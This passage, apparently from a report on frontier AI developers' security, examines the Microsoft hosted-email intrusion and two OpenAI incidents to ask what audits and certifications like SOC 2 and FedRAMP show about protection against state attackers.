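The attackers who breached Target stole card data for profit. The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's hosted email is closer to the danger frontier developers face, because the attackers were spies. In May and June of that year, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organizations, from the accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

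The stolen mailboxes were on Microsoft's hosted office suite, which had a FedRAMP authorization and was covered by SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, the three credentials AI developers cite most often. The attackers got in using a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired in 2021. The key should never have worked for government mailboxes. An assessor who concentrated on the government service might have had no reason to examine how Microsoft managed keys for its consumer products.

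The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated serious incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after the process caused an outage, and had no automatic warning that an old key was still in use. Other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The board also criticized Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months. At the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key.

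The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security staff had written their own alert using detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive license. Without that alert, the spies might have kept their access for much longer, and the breach might never have been counted in any statistics.

Microsoft gave more customers access to detailed logs and in November 2023 began a company-wide program to improve its security. After the board's report, it tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security, and its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. The email service kept its FedRAMP authorization. The board recommended that FedRAMP be able to conduct special reviews after serious incidents, which implies that the existing process did not respond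 adequately to new evidence about a product. Less than nine months after the report, FedRAMP authorized GCC High, the related product that its reviewers had not been confident was secure.

The intrusion shows that a state can break into a service with several strong credentials without the company that runs it noticing. It doesn't show that customers would have been safer with a less thoroughly audited alternative. In 2021, hackers linked to China had exploited flaws in one such alternative, the version of Microsoft's email software that customers run on their own servers, and attackers broke into tens of thousands of organizations.

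### Incidents at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. *The New York Times*, which reported the theft in July 2024, said the hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed he was a private individual with no known connection to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

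An audit of OpenAI's commercial products would not necessarily cover a forum for its researchers. Even if it did, a SOC 2 audit concerns commitments to customers, and OpenAI gave as its reason for not disclosing the theft that customers had lost nothing. The forum contained research know-how of the kind that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider valuable to a competitor or a foreign state. The theft remained secret for more than a year, so anyone counting public breaches in 2023 would have missed it.

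The second incident was closer to what auditors examine. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyze traffic on the website for its API customers, and copied a file containing some of those customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. OpenAI said the attacker had not entered its systems or obtained passwords, payment details or the content of API requests. The company did not attribute the attack to a state. It stopped using Mixpanel and announced stricter reviews of its other suppliers.

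OpenAI's most recent SOC 2 report covers both the product involved and the period when the exposure occurred. Since the SOC 2 criteria include suppliers, the auditor had reason to ask how OpenAI chose Mixpanel and what data it sent there, but not to test Mixpanel's own defenses. A customer with access to the report could check whether it lists any exceptions in OpenAI's management of suppliers. A clean opinion would not be surprising, because a company can follow a reasonable procedure for choosing suppliers and still choose one that is later breached.

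Neither incident reveals much about how well OpenAI protects its weights. In both cases the attacker apparently did not get into the systems that hold the weights, either because those systems were well defended or because he never tried.

Breaches like these show that a credential doesn't guarantee security, and the Microsoft case shows this for a state attacker in particular. They don't show that credentials are useless, because nobody knows how many attacks the audited controls prevented or how the same companies would have fared without those controls. A fair test would compare many similar companies with and without the credential. There are few frontier developers, and the leading ones mostly hold the same credentials, so their breach records are unlikely ever to allow that comparison.
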